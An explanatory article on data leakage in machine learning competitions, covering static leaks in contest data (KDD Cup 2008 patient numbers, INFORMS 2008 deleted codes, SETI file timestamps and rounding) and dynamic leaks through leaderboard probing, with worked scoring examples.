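# Data leakage in machine learning competitions: static leaks in the data and dynamic leaks through the scoring system

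## How a contest is scored and the two ways its answers leak

In a machine learning competition, many teams attempt the same prediction problem, such as picking out the scans that show a tumour or the customers who are about to leave. The organisers rank the teams by how well their predictions match hidden answers. A company, university or research group supplies the data and often a prize. Many contests run on dedicated websites. The best known is Kaggle, which listed 1,461 competitions, open or finished, when Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied its records for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019).

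The format grew out of everyday practice in machine learning, where programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers split their examples in two, train a program on one part and test it on the other. A benchmark is a fixed split that everybody uses. Benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s and caught on in the late 1980s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

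A contest has a deadline and an organizer who holds the answers, and its ranking is meaningful only if the contestants don't have them. The answers can leak in two ways. The data may already reveal them when the contest opens, or the scores contestants receive during the contest may reveal them gradually. The first is usually called data leakage, and some researchers use the term for the second as well.

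### How a submission earns its rank

The organisers start with rows of data, each holding the inputs for one case and its known true answer, or label. They publish some rows with labels as the training set and the rest without labels as the test set. A contestant builds a model, which is a program that has learned from the training set to turn inputs into a prediction. The contestant then runs it on the test inputs and uploads a file with one prediction for every test row. The scoring server compares that file with the hidden labels and returns a score.

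According to Roelofs and colleagues, Kaggle divides the test set into a public split and a private split and shuffles their rows together, so that contestants should not know which split a row belongs to. The server scores every submission on both splits but shows only the public score, which appears on a running table of results called the leaderboard. When the contest closes, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the winner. Hugging Face, another platform, tells contestants in its guide *Understanding the leaderboard* to select a set number of their submissions for the final ranking, so teams must choose them without having seen their private scores.

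The public score is meant to help contestants identify promising approaches, but platforms limit how often contestants can see it. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) examines a Kaggle contest in which each contestant could request at most five scores a day.

Some platforms count the public rows again in the final score. Under the rules of one contest on the platform Zindi (2020), the public leaderboard used about half of the test set and the final leaderboard used all of it. A contestant asked on the forum what would stop people from probing the public half for answers. The organisers' reply in DrivenData's *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?* describes the same arrangement, with a third to a half of the test rows public. In some contests, Kaggle instead withholds even the test inputs. Packt's *snooping on the leaderboard* describes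 these "code competitions", in which contestants submit a program and Kaggle runs it on rows they have never seen.

The server also needs a rule for turning predictions into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of rows an entry gets right. Log-loss suits entries that give probabilities. It is the average, over all rows, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the entry gave to the correct answer. A lower log-loss is better.

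- Two rows, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 on the correct answers, cost 0.22 and 0.69, for a log-loss of 0.46.
- If the entry had given the second correct answer only 0.01, that row would have cost 4.61 and the log-loss would have been 2.41.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", applies to yes-or-no questions. It equals the probability that an entry ranks a randomly chosen positive row above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Only the order of the guesses matters. The following example comes from *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015).

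- Four rows receive guesses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the positives are the first and the third.
- Of the four pairs that match a positive with a negative, the guesses order three correctly and one wrongly (0.5 for a positive, 0.6 for a negative), so the AUC is 0.75.

Tiny differences in these scores decide contests. In the 2015 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, first and second place differed by 0.0003 in AUC.

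### What the score is supposed to estimate

The sponsor already has the answers to the test rows. It uses the test score to estimate how well a method will do on new data, such as next month's scans or next year's customers.

Let D be the whole population of cases that a model f might be used on, and let L_D(f) be the model's average loss, or penalty for errors, over that population. Nobody can compute L_D(f) directly. Let S be a test set drawn at random from D, and let L_S(f) be the average loss on S. If f does not depend on S, then L_S(f) is close to L_D(f), and gets closer as S grows. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on n rows has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or about 0.57 percentage points for 5,000 rows.

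The random draw matters because a model mostly learns correlations and cannot distinguish those that reflect causes from those that don't. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a position paper written largely by Kaggle staff, that when training and test rows are drawn independently from the same distribution, every correlation that held in training also holds in the test. The test score is then a reasonable guide to future cases, provided they come from that distribution too.

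Contests make it hard to keep an entry independent of the test answers. An entry that simply contained the labels of S would score perfectly but could predict nothing else. Much weaker dependence also does damage. In *The reusable holdout*, Moritz Hardt (2015) argues that independence is lost once a team changes its model because of a score on the held-out rows. From then on the model depends on those rows, and its score on them may keep rising while its true performance does not improve. Roelofs and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting and measure it by the gap L_D(f) − L_S(f). Since contestants get no feedback from the private split until the end, the private loss can stand in for L_D(f), and the difference between private and public loss approximates the gap.

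### Leakage and legitimacy

A leak can also exist before anyone submits anything. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Later writers most often start from this definition. The paper followed controversies over two public contests, the INFORMS Data Mining Challenge of 2010 and the IJCNN Social Network Challenge of 2011.

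The word "legitimately" matters most in that definition, because every useful input carries information about the target. An input is illegitimate when it gives the model information that would be unavailable in its intended use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other inputs, whether the patient took drugs for it. That information does not exist yet for a new patient, and there is nothing left to predict for a patient already on the drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that judging legitimacy takes knowledge of the field, so they do not try to subdivide this type of leakage.

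Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the 2012 definition, described a less obvious case in the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Researchers at Amazon wanted to predict who would buy jewellery from what people had bought in other categories. Their model predicted that customers who had spent nothing in those categories were extremely likely to be jewellery buyers. The database included only people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. Using purchases up to a certain date to predict purchases after it removes the flaw.

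Perlich stresses that this is not overfitting in the technical sense, because the pattern also exists in the held-out rows, which come from the same database. Holding out data therefore cannot reveal the leak. She also says that whether an input is legitimate depends on the model's intended use. A model that will only run at the hospitals that supplied its training data could fairly use the hospital as an input, but in a model meant for other hospitals the same input would be a leak.

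Perlich thinks contestants may fairly use anything they find in a contest's data set, though she concedes that rivals have disagreed. Even when the rules allow it, using a leaked column produces a score that misstates how the model will do on new cases. To prevent leaks, Kaufman and colleagues propose managing the data in a disciplined way and then applying a "learn-predict separation", in which whoever prepares the data keeps the evidence for building the model apart from the cases it must predict. Organisers can do this, but contestants receive the data already prepared and can only look for signs of a leak.

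### Static and dynamic leakage

The terms "static" and "dynamic" leakage come from Whitehill's 2015 paper. Whitehill wrote that people had traditionally defined leakage in the static sense, as when a step in preparing the data leaves a trace that lets some inputs reveal the label. Whitehill called leakage through a scoring server dynamic, because the server's reply to a submission can disclose particular labels or narrow down the possibilities. In the four-row example above, only one of the sixteen possible labelings gives those guesses an AUC of 0.75, so a contestant who saw that score would know every label. In 2017 Whitehill did something similar with log-loss in a live contest on cervical screening.

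Dynamic leakage can happen without any intent to extract the answers. A team that submits thirty versions of a model and keeps the changes that raise the public score also lets the hidden labels shape its entry, though much more slowly than a contestant who sends probe submissions, which are entries designed to reveal those labels.

"Static" and "dynamic" are not standard terms for leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings (training and test data not properly separated, illegitimate inputs, and a test set that does not represent the population of interest) and use neither term. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, use the words to describe benchmarks, and trace a move from static to dynamic benchmarking as a defence against test questions appearing in training data.

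Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object to the idea of dynamic leakage as well as the term. In their view, repeated use of one test set is a multiple comparisons problem, where running enough tests will produce a good result by luck. That biases the evaluation, but they would not call it a leak because no knowledge passes from the test data into training. Their description fits a researcher who tries twenty finished models on one test set and reports the best, but it fits probe submissions badly, because those reveal actual labels that the contestant can write into the next entry or train on. Most contest work falls somewhere between, with teams using each score to develop the next version of the model. "Dynamic leakage" is a fair name for this, though the amount leaked may be very small.

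### The same model under each leak

Suppose a test set of 10,000 rows is split randomly into equal public and private halves, and a model that uses no leaked information is 80% accurate. It gets about 4,000 of the 5,000 rows right in each half.

Suppose the data also has a static leak, a column that reveals the answer for 20% of all rows. Those rows are no easier or harder than the rest. Because the organisers split the rows at random, about 1,000 of the leaked rows land in each split. The entry gets all of these right, plus 80% of the other 4,000, which is 3,200. It therefore scores about 4,200 out of 5,000, or 84%, on both splits.

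If the column is removed and the contestant instead works out the labels of 500 public rows from reported scores, the entry gets those 500 right plus 80% of the remaining 4,500. That makes 4,100 correct out of 5,000, or 82%, on the public split. Its accuracy on the private split is still 80%.

| Entry | Public score | Private score | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
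| With the leaked column | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| With 500 public labels learned from scores | 82% | 80% | 80% |

The private split reveals the 500 learned labels, because the entry's score drops two points when the private scores come out, and those labels don't count toward the final ranking. The leaked column raises the public and private scores equally, so the two agree perfectly and the contest looks healthy. Its four points remain in the final ranking, where much smaller margins decide prizes. The error would show only on cases that lack the column.

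The private split has two limits. It can't reliably expose a contestant who has learned only a few labels, because the drop in score is too small to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 rows on each side, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A two-point drop stands out, but a contestant who had learned only 100 labels would score 80.4% on the public split and 80% on the private one. The split also doesn't fully remove the advantage on platforms such as Zindi and DrivenData, where the final ranking covers the whole test set. The 500 learned labels still count there, and the entry finishes on 81%, one point above an equally good model without them.

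### Cases on the border

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Sculley and colleagues treat it as a specific form of leakage, and it counts as static because the answers are available before anyone submits an entry. It is mostly a concern for language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of internet text. If the private rows were online along with the public ones, a private split won't reveal the contamination.

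It is less clear whether using test inputs without their labels counts as leakage. Contestants usually have these inputs, and some use them in preprocessing, for instance by rescaling a column with an average taken over both training and test rows. Kapoor and Narayanan list this kind of preprocessing as leakage. Apicella and colleagues reply that it depends on the task, and that using the test inputs is valid if the goal is to label one fixed and known set of cases (transductive learning). A contest is formally a task of this kind, but its sponsor generally wants a model for new cases. As long as the inputs contain no illegitimate information about the answers, no answer has leaked, though the score may still slightly overstate how well the method works.

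The two channels can also work together. The lecture *leaderboard probing and examples of rare data leaks*, from a course on competitive data science, describes contests in which all rows with the same identifier share the same label. This flaw in the data may not reveal the label on its own, but a contestant can find it with a probe submission that sets every prediction for one identifier close to 0. The label is 0 if the public score improves and 1 if it worsens. Because the identifier also occurs in the private split, the contestant then knows those private answers too. The lecturer says this was a key to winning the Red Hat and West Nile contests.

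In the 10,000-row example, suppose each of the 500 public rows shares its identifier with one private row. The private score then also rises to 82%. This closes the gap between the public and private scores, so the private split no longer exposes the learned labels, just as it did not expose the leaked column.

A probe can exploit a much looser regularity than a shared identifier. In a Kaggle contest on pairs of questions from the website Quora, the share of positive rows differed between the training and test sets but was apparently the same in the public and private splits. Under log-loss, a contestant can find that share with one submission that gives every row the same probability. If that probability is 0.2, each positive row has a loss of 1.609 and each negative row a loss of 0.223, so a score of 0.639 means that 30% of the public rows are positive. Contestants used the share to rebalance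 their training data, and according to the lecturer their leaderboard scores improved sharply.

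## Two medical contests of 2008: labels revealed by patient numbers and deleted codes

A team from IBM Research and Tel Aviv University won two medical contests in 2008, both of which contained static leaks, and published accounts of how it had won and the leaks it had used. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) covers the KDD Cup, and *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) compares it with a contest run by INFORMS, an American society for operations research.

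Hospitals had collected both sets of records for their own purposes, long before the contests. The organisers then had to hide some information, such as the patients' identities in one contest and the diagnosis to be predicted in the other. In both contests, the data still contained traces of how the organisers had assembled or altered it.

### Patient numbers in the KDD Cup

*KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data* (Krishnapuram, 2008) announced a contest on the early detection of breast cancer from X-ray images, with data supplied by Siemens Medical Solutions. Siemens software had marked suspicious spots, called candidates, on four images per patient (two views of each breast). Contestants received each candidate's position and 117 numbers describing it, but not the images. The organisers did not explain what the numbers meant. The training set covered 1,712 patients, 118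 of them with cancer, and 102,294 candidates, 623 of them malignant.

The contest had two tasks. In the first, contestants ranked the candidates from most to least suspicious, and the scoring reflected how a radiologist might work down such a list. As one moves down the ranking, the FROC curve (free-response receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of ill patients with at least one malignant spot flagged against the number of false alarms per image. The score was the area under this curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, or about one per patient. A perfect entry would score 0.1, so a score of 0.09 means that the entry found 90% of the patients with cancer, on average over that range.

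In the second task, contestants tried to list as many healthy patients as possible. A single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

Each patient also had an identification number, which should have carried no information about cancer. But the team found that the numbers fell into three widely separated ranges with very different rates of disease. The rate was 36% among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 1% among the 414 between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% among the 1,044 above 4,000,000. In the last range, all 18 patients with cancer had numbers below 4,870,000, and only three healthy patients did. The team therefore split that range in two and worked with four groups.

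| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% (18 patients) |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data, so it was not an accident of the training set. It could easily have been one, because the team chose the cut at 4,870,000 after looking at the labels. The team therefore gave its model the group as an extra input.

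Perlich and colleagues guessed that Siemens had merged patients from different institutions. A screening clinic sees few cancers and a treatment centre sees many, so if each had its own series of patient numbers, the number would show where a patient had been examined. In a footnote, the team recorded the organisers' later explanation that they had combined examples from different time periods to increase the number of positive cases. Perlich later said again, in the Data Skeptic interview, that the data came from four locations. The footnote is the better evidence because it reports what the people who built the data set said. On either account, the number showed which batch a patient came from, and the batches differed in the share of patients who were ill.

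### How much the number was worth

The winning entry scored 0.0933 on the first task and the runner-up 0.089. Because the team did not have the test labels, it measured the effect of the patient number by splitting its training data in half. On that split, a linear model scored 0.0834 without the number and 0.0882 with it. Averaging several such models raised the score to 0.0900, and reordering the list of spots raised it to 0.0930. The reordering used no leaked information and moved each patient's most suspicious spot towards the top, because the metric gives no credit for a second malignant spot in the same patient.

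The patient number therefore added 0.0048 on the team's own data, slightly more than its winning margin of 0.0043. This makes the team's lead over the runner-up hard to attribute to better modelling, though the two figures come from different patients and so don't prove that the team would have lost without the leak. In the interview, Perlich remembered the gain as "easily thirty percent", but the 2008 figures give about 6%.

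The organisers also recognised a second team. Lo, Chang and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Learning to improve area-under-FROC for imbalanced medical data classification* that their entry outperformed the others "given the same set of features" and was chosen as joint winner. It appears to be the entry that scored 0.089. Chang's thesis, *Efficient Training for Imbalance Data and Threshold Analysis for Self-training* (2009), gives the combined model's result as 89% of the maximum and describes only the 117 image measurements as inputs. After the contest, Chang reached 91.4% by letting the models label some of the test candidates and retraining on them, which closed about half of the gap to the winners without using the patient number.

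The leak was decisive in the second task. Models that did not use the patient number typically placed an ill patient among the first 200 or so on their list of healthy people. These ill patients came from the small group numbered between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000. Models that used the number put the whole group numbered above 4,870,000 first and did not reach an ill patient until around position 1,100. That group had 970 patients in the test data. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and says the leak explains the huge gap between its entry and the next best.

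Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem. If the batches came from different machines or different periods, the images might also differ slightly, for example in average shade of grey. Perlich and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict a candidate's group from the 117 image measurements. They used only benign candidates, because a model that saw malignant ones could have recognised the groups by their cancer rates. The model identified the group below 20,000 with an AUC of 0.865 and the group above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75.

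They concluded that any reasonable model could partly infer a patient's group from the image measurements, and therefore the likelihood of cancer. All the contestants had probably benefited without knowing it, so all the reported scores were probably too high. The experiment does not show by how much, which would have required patients from a hospital outside the data set. It also does not establish that the machines were the cause, since healthy patients in the first group might differ medically from those in the last. But it does mean that the 0.0834 "without the number" was not a leak-free baseline, and that the 0.0048 understates the leak's total effect.

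### Deleted codes in the INFORMS contest

INFORMS ran its first data mining contest in the same year. Its subject came from an announcement by Medicare, the US public health insurer, that it would stop paying hospitals for infections that patients caught there. Street (2008), in *INFORMS Data Mining Contest*, first asked contestants to identify patients who would be diagnosed with MRSA, an infection resistant to common antibiotics. Contestants soon found only 20 such cases in the hospital file, and the organisers switched to pneumonia. The organisers could not reliably tell from the records which patients had caught pneumonia in hospital, so in July they simplified the task to finding any patient who had been, or would be, diagnosed with it. Street wrote on the contest blog that this made the labels unambiguous but the task substantially less clinically relevant.

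The data came in four linked tables: about 39,000 hospital records, 210,000 medical conditions, 629,000 medications and 68,000 rows of demographic information. Each hospital record could hold up to four diagnosis codes, and the record was positive if any of them was a code for pneumonia. Pneumonia codes also appeared in the condition and medication tables, so the organisers had to remove them from all three tables before releasing the test files.

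According to *Part 1 submission instructions* (Street, 2008), the organisers deleted every pneumonia code from the hospital records. In the other two tables they deleted every row containing such a code, and they removed an alternative set of diagnosis codes from the medications. Street hoped that this would "remove any leakers". Teams then emailed a ranking of the 17,687 test records, and the organisers judged one entry per team, so nobody could learn from earlier scores.

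The organisers had deleted the codes from the hospital table but left the rest of each record unchanged. One of the remaining columns, SPECCOND, was 1 when the record concerned a specific medical condition rather than, for instance, an accounting entry. Four invented records illustrate the effect of the deletion.

| Original codes | SPECCOND | Codes after deletion | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
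| Pneumonia | 1 | None | Certainly pneumonia |
| Pneumonia, heart failure | 1 | Heart failure | Nothing certain |
| Hip fracture | 1 | Hip fracture | Nothing certain |
| None (accounting entry) | Blank | None | Nothing certain |

In the first record, the 1 indicates a condition, so there must once have been a code for it. The organisers had removed only pneumonia codes. If no code is left, every code the record had was for pneumonia, so the record can be identified as positive without medical knowledge or statistics.

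The contestants had part of the evidence in June, well before the test files came out. One of them noted on the contest blog that 257 training records had both a pneumonia code and a value for SPECCOND, and the value was always 1. The contestant wanted to know whether the column helped identify infections caught in hospital, and concluded that it did not. The codes were still in place then, so there was nothing to exploit.

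The leak did not reveal every case. A pneumonia patient with a second diagnosis looked like any other patient, and SPECCOND was blank in some pneumonia records. Still, Rosset and colleagues could mark a substantial share of the records as certain positives, and others as certain negatives. Their analysis suggests that the leak alone had an AUC of 0.84. Their full entry scored 0.88, and the second-place entry scored 0.83.

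An AUC of 0.84 gives a rough estimate of how much the leak disclosed. Suppose the leak identifies a share f of the positives and a share g of the negatives with certainty, and gives no information about the rest. A positive and a negative are then ordered correctly unless both are unidentified, in which case their order is random. The AUC is therefore 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)/2, which equals 0.84 when (1 − f)(1 − g) = 0.32. This happens, for example, if the leak identifies 68% of the positives and no negatives, or half of the positives and 36% of the negatives.

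LatentView, an analytics company, was the runner-up. Its announcement, carried in KDnuggets' *LatentView among the winners at INFORMS 2008 Data Mining Contest* (2008), described a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.8304 that scored patients on their risk of catching pneumonia during a surgical procedure. The contest did not test this, because its labels covered any pneumonia diagnosis and its test records contained information from after the diagnosis. The announcement does not mention the leak, and the company may well have benefited from it without noticing.

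### Models that used the leak unprompted

In the KDD Cup, somebody had to decide to feed the patient number to a model, but in the INFORMS contest a model could use the leak without any such decision. The INFORMS team added an input that encoded the leak explicitly, but its model reached the same 0.88 without that input.

The reason lies partly in how contestants had to prepare their training data. The training files still contained the pneumonia codes, and each team had to build its labels from them. It then had to remove the codes from the inputs, because otherwise the model could predict pneumonia directly from them. A team that removed the codes in the same way as the organisers created the same gaps in its correctly labelled training records. Any sufficiently flexible model could then learn that an empty record meant pneumonia.

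The team used a system called ACORA, which turns linked tables into a single table that an ordinary model can use. It works in four steps:

- It follows the identifiers that link the tables and collects, for each hospital record, everything related to it, such as all the patient's medications and conditions.
- It condenses each collection into single values. For numbers it takes averages, minimums and maximums. For categories such as drug names, it measures how closely the patient's collection resembles the typical collection of positive cases and that of negative cases.
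- It keeps the values that predict the label best on their own.
- It fits a logistic regression or a set of decision trees to them.

Rosset and colleagues say only that this process "probably captured the leakage in some way". One likely explanation is that they had moved all diagnosis codes into the condition table, which left a patient who had only pneumonia with an empty collection there. An empty collection produces an unusual value when ACORA compares it with typical ones, and the second and third steps would pick out that value as a strong predictor. With all four tables, ACORA raised the AUC from 0.8 to 0.9 in the team's own tests, but the team did not determine how much of the gain came from useful medical history and how much came from the gaps.

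A much simpler model could do it too. In one experiment the team fitted a logistic regression that used the number of condition codes on a record, k, which runs from 0 to 4. Treated as an ordinary number, k enters the model through a single weight:

log-odds of pneumonia = a + b·k + (other inputs)

The predicted risk must then either rise or fall steadily with k. In the altered data, however, records with no codes were unusually likely to be positive, and the risk did not change evenly as k increased. A single weight b cannot describe that pattern, and the model's AUC on held-out data was 0.80.

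The team then treated k as a categorical variable, meaning that each value has its own weight:

log-odds of pneumonia = a + c_k + (other inputs)

The model could now give a large weight to k = 0 without affecting other values of k. Together with a high weight for SPECCOND = 1, this captured the leak almost exactly, and the AUC rose to 0.88. Many analysts would make that change routinely, and they would have seen the higher held-out score as an improvement.

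That is why the authors consider the INFORMS case more worrying for commercial work. Companies commonly test a predictive model on historical data before buying it, and somebody has to prepare that data much as the contest organisers did. In the authors' experience, many of these trials contain leaks that nobody involved notices.

### Three ways to detect a leak

Rosset and colleagues describe three ways to look for leaks, but they are "by no means certain" that they found all the leaks in the two contests.

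The team relied on exploratory data analysis, which means examining the data with few assumptions about its contents and tracing the source of any unexpected pattern. They call it something of a lost art in their field. In the KDD Cup, the decisive step was plotting the candidates against patient number, which nobody would ordinarily consider a predictor of cancer. In the INFORMS data, the same kind of inspection led them to the faults in how codes had been deleted. Perlich said in the Data Skeptic interview that the team came upon the patient number by accident, and that including it allowed her to prove that something was wrong with the data. Inspection depends a good deal on luck and patience, and it works best for leaks in a single visible column. It would have had little chance of finding the faint differences between images in the KDD Cup, which the team looked for only because the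 patient number had already made them suspicious.

Another method is to decide in advance what a reasonable model should achieve and investigate any model that does much better or much worse. In the interview, Perlich gave the examples of a stock market model with an AUC above 0.55 and an advertising model that gave about 5% of people a more than 90% chance of clicking on an advertisement. She thinks human behaviour is not that predictable. Where nobody has a firm expectation, the analyst can compare several models on the same task. The jump from 0.80 to 0.88 should have raised concern because it came from such a small change to the model and because it implied an odd relation between the number of diagnoses and the risk of pneumonia.

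This would have caught the INFORMS leak but probably not the one in the KDD Cup, where the patient number raised the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, a gain that any decent new input might produce. The leak through the image measurements raised every model's score at once, so comparing models could not expose it. Detecting it would have required an outside comparison, such as how well similar software performs in hospitals that did not supply the data.

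The remaining method is to get close to real use as early as possible. The developers ask the people who will use the model what data will be available when it makes a prediction. If they can, they also run the model for a while and compare its performance with the estimate from historical data. This is the only one of the three methods that could have measured the inflation in the KDD Cup scores. Contestants can't use it because they have only the files, but an organiser could do something similar by testing the entries on patients from another hospital or a later period.

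### Fixing the inputs before the outcome is known

The main remedy the paper proposes is to separate inputs and outcome in time. Most medical predictions support a decision, such as whether to take a biopsy or give preventive treatment, and some information becomes known only after that decision. Let t(x) be the moment of prediction for a case with inputs x, and let the outcome y be determined at t(x) + Δt. Every value in x must have been observed by t(x), and nothing that happened afterwards may have altered it. The paper states that this separation guarantees freedom from leakage if it is carried out successfully.

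This is hard to do because databases are constantly updated and often keep only the latest version of a record. The researchers met this problem at IBM when predicting which companies would buy certain products in 2007. They wanted to add text from the companies' websites but could only obtain the current versions. Some of these mentioned IBM products by name because the companies had bought them in the meantime. The researchers removed the product names by hand, the same kind of repair that had failed in the INFORMS contest, and conceded that subtler traces might remain.

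The fault still occurs. *Future Data Leakage in (subset of) MIMIC-IV Readmission EHR Dataset* (2025), a student's account of a class contest on predicting hospital readmission, describes a short rule based on counts of hospital visits that reached an AUC of 0.95 and first place on the public leaderboard. As the title indicates, the rule used information from the future, because a count over the whole file includes visits after the one in question, and the model is supposed to predict whether there is a later visit. The professor banned the technique.

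The INFORMS task, as the organisers set it, breaks the rule. A hospital record covers a whole stay, and staff continue to add to it after a patient develops pneumonia, so removing the pneumonia codes leaves all the other consequences of the illness in place. One contestant raised a similar objection on the blog in July, noting that the number of nights spent in hospital and whether the patient had an operation would not be known at admission. Rosset and colleagues think that no version of the task based on individual hospital records could comply. They suggest instead using everything known about a patient up to some date to predict whether pneumonia will appear within a fixed period after it.

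That design would also have made the deletions unnecessary, because diagnoses made after the chosen date would never enter the inputs and earlier ones could stay. But it requires a date for every record and diagnosis. The hospital data had no precise time stamps, so the organisers could not have used this design with the files they had, and the contestants could not have repaired the data.

The rule is harder to apply to the KDD Cup. The authors think that whether the patient number was a leak depends on how patients came to be in each group. If a patient was in a group because she had cancer, the number reflects the outcome and using it breaks the rule. If the groups were, for example, regions with different rates of cancer, a model for those same regions could legitimately use the number. Even then, the authors would prefer a direct indicator of whatever causes the difference to a range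 of identification numbers.

They judge that the first situation applied in this contest, and the organisers' explanation supports this view. If Siemens drew on other time periods to find more patients with cancer, then whether patients had cancer affected who was included in the data.

The rule can miss this kind of leak if one applies it only to columns. A hospital may well have issued the number when the patient first registered, before anyone knew whether she was ill, and the number would then have passed a check of dates. But the choice of which patients to include came after the diagnosis. An organiser who relies on separation in time therefore has to apply it to the rows as well, by choosing patients using only what was known at the moment of prediction and then looking up what happened to them.

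## File dates, row order and shared statistics: leaks from processing the data

The pneumonia codes leaked because the organisers had deleted something. Even when nobody deletes anything, the software that prepares the files can give away a contest's answers by leaving traces, such as the time it saved each file. A leak of this kind forced Kaggle to restart a contest in 2021. Contestants can cause another kind of leak when they process the data after downloading it, by carrying information from the test rows into the training rows. This second kind is much more common and usually does much less harm.

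### File dates and rounding in the SETI contest

Breakthrough Listen, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, searches for radio signals from other civilisations. In 2021 it ran a contest on Kaggle with a prize of $15,000, according to HeroX's *SETI Breakthrough Listen*. The project's telescopes alternate between a target star and other stars. A signal from the target should appear only when the telescope points at it, while interference from Earth appears throughout. Nobody has a confirmed alien signal to train on, so the organisers added artificial signals to real recordings. Contestants had to identify the recordings that contained these signals, and Kaggle scored them by AUC.

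Sculley and colleagues describe two faults in these files. The organisers had processed them in order of label and had kept their timestamps, so sorting the files by time would put all of one class before the other. Since AUC depends only on order, a contestant could submit each file's time as its prediction without knowing where the first class ended. This would rank every positive above every negative, or below, in which case the contestant could reverse the order.

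The other fault was that the organisers had computed the artificial signals in 16-bit numbers, while the background recordings used 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit number keeps about three significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. Between 1 and 2, the 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 1/1,024, so multiplying such a value by 1,024 always gives a whole number. The invented example below rounds three background readings to 16 bits.

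| 32-bit reading | Reading × 1,024 | After rounding to 16 bits | Rounded value × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2345678 | 1,264.197 | 1.234375 | 1,264 |
| 1.5071234 | 1,543.294 | 1.506836 | 1,543 |
| 1.8765432 | 1,921.580 | 1.876953 | 1,922 |

The whole-number test separates the two sets of readings completely, even though their averages are almost the same (1.53941 before rounding and 1.53939 after) and a plot would show no difference. The 32-bit format has 8,192 times as many values between 1 and 2 as the 16-bit format, so the chance that three evenly spread 32-bit readings all pass the test is about 1 in 550 billion. The real signals lay on top of a background, which would have made the trace less tidy than in this example. But a consistent difference in texture is enough for a model to learn from, and the contestant may not notice. The difference would be useless at a telescope, where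 a real signal and the noise around it pass through the same electronics.

### The restart

According to *SETIまとめ* (a summary of the contest), a set of slides by the contestant start (2021), the leak made 100% accuracy possible and Kaggle restarted the contest. Another contestant, the blogger AI_ML_DL (2021), copied out a reply that Kaggle's staff posted about a month before the contest ended. The staff wrote that a handful of data scientists launched around 50 contests a year, and that worrying about leakage "keeps us up at night".

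The organisers issued new training and test sets and left the old, leaky data available. The old files were still useful because they contained signals with known labels. *宇宙人コンペ振り返り* (安部, 2021), a medical student's look back at the contest, describes training a model first on the old data and then on the new.

About a quarter of the teams seem not to have returned after the restart. The blogger had counted 1,001 teams when reporting the leak, and Albumentations' *SETI Breakthrough Listen* lists 768 in the final standings, though the two counts come from different sources. According to 安部, teams that did return saw a gap of about 0.1 between their scores on their own held-out data and their leaderboard scores. The new test recordings were noisier than the training recordings and contained kinds of signal that the training set lacked.

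The final ranking contains a further oddity. The winner's private score was 0.968, the runner-up's was 0.812, and the next eight places lay between 0.798 and 0.805. As start reconstructs it, the winning team did two unusual things:

- It compared models that did equally well on its own data but differently on the leaderboard. Looking at the recordings on which they disagreed, it found S-shaped signals that occurred only in the test set, and it added artificial ones to its training data.
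- It found that several recordings shared the same background. After adjusting each column of the image to an average of zero, it could subtract one such recording from another, which removed the noise and left the signal.

Many contestants thought the second step mattered more, although its details are uncertain. If the account is right, the new data still contained a leak. A telescope does not record the same noise twice, so a model in real use could never subtract one recording's background from another's. The examples shared backgrounds only because of how the organisers had generated them. By the 2012 definition, such information is not legitimately available, even though finding it took far more skill than sorting files by date.

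### Row order and random seeds

In the TalkingData contest on Kaggle (2018), entrants predicted which clicks on mobile ads would lead the user to download the advertised app. Only about 0.25% of the 185 million training clicks did. Sculley and colleagues report that among clicks with the same timestamp, those that led to a download were listed after those that did not.

Suppose that 400 clicks share a timestamp and one of them led to a download. A contestant guessing at random has a 1 in 400 chance of picking it, but one who knows about the leak can find it in the last row. Some groups of clicks contain no download, so the last row is not always a download, but it is far more likely to be one than any other row.

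A contestant can exploit row order without meaning to. In click data, an obvious input is a running count, such as how many times the same address has clicked so far. If the rows are sorted by time, the counts within a single second depend on the order of the rows in the file, and a positive row tends to get a higher count than it would after a random shuffle. The model then benefits from the leak as the models in the INFORMS contest did.

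In Predict AI Model Runtime (2023), where contestants predicted how fast AI programs would run under different compiler settings, the organisers shuffled the data but used the same random seed for two parts of it. A seed is the number from which a computer generates a series of apparently random choices, and the same seed always produces the same series. Two lists of equal length, shuffled by the same method with the same seed, are therefore rearranged in the same way.

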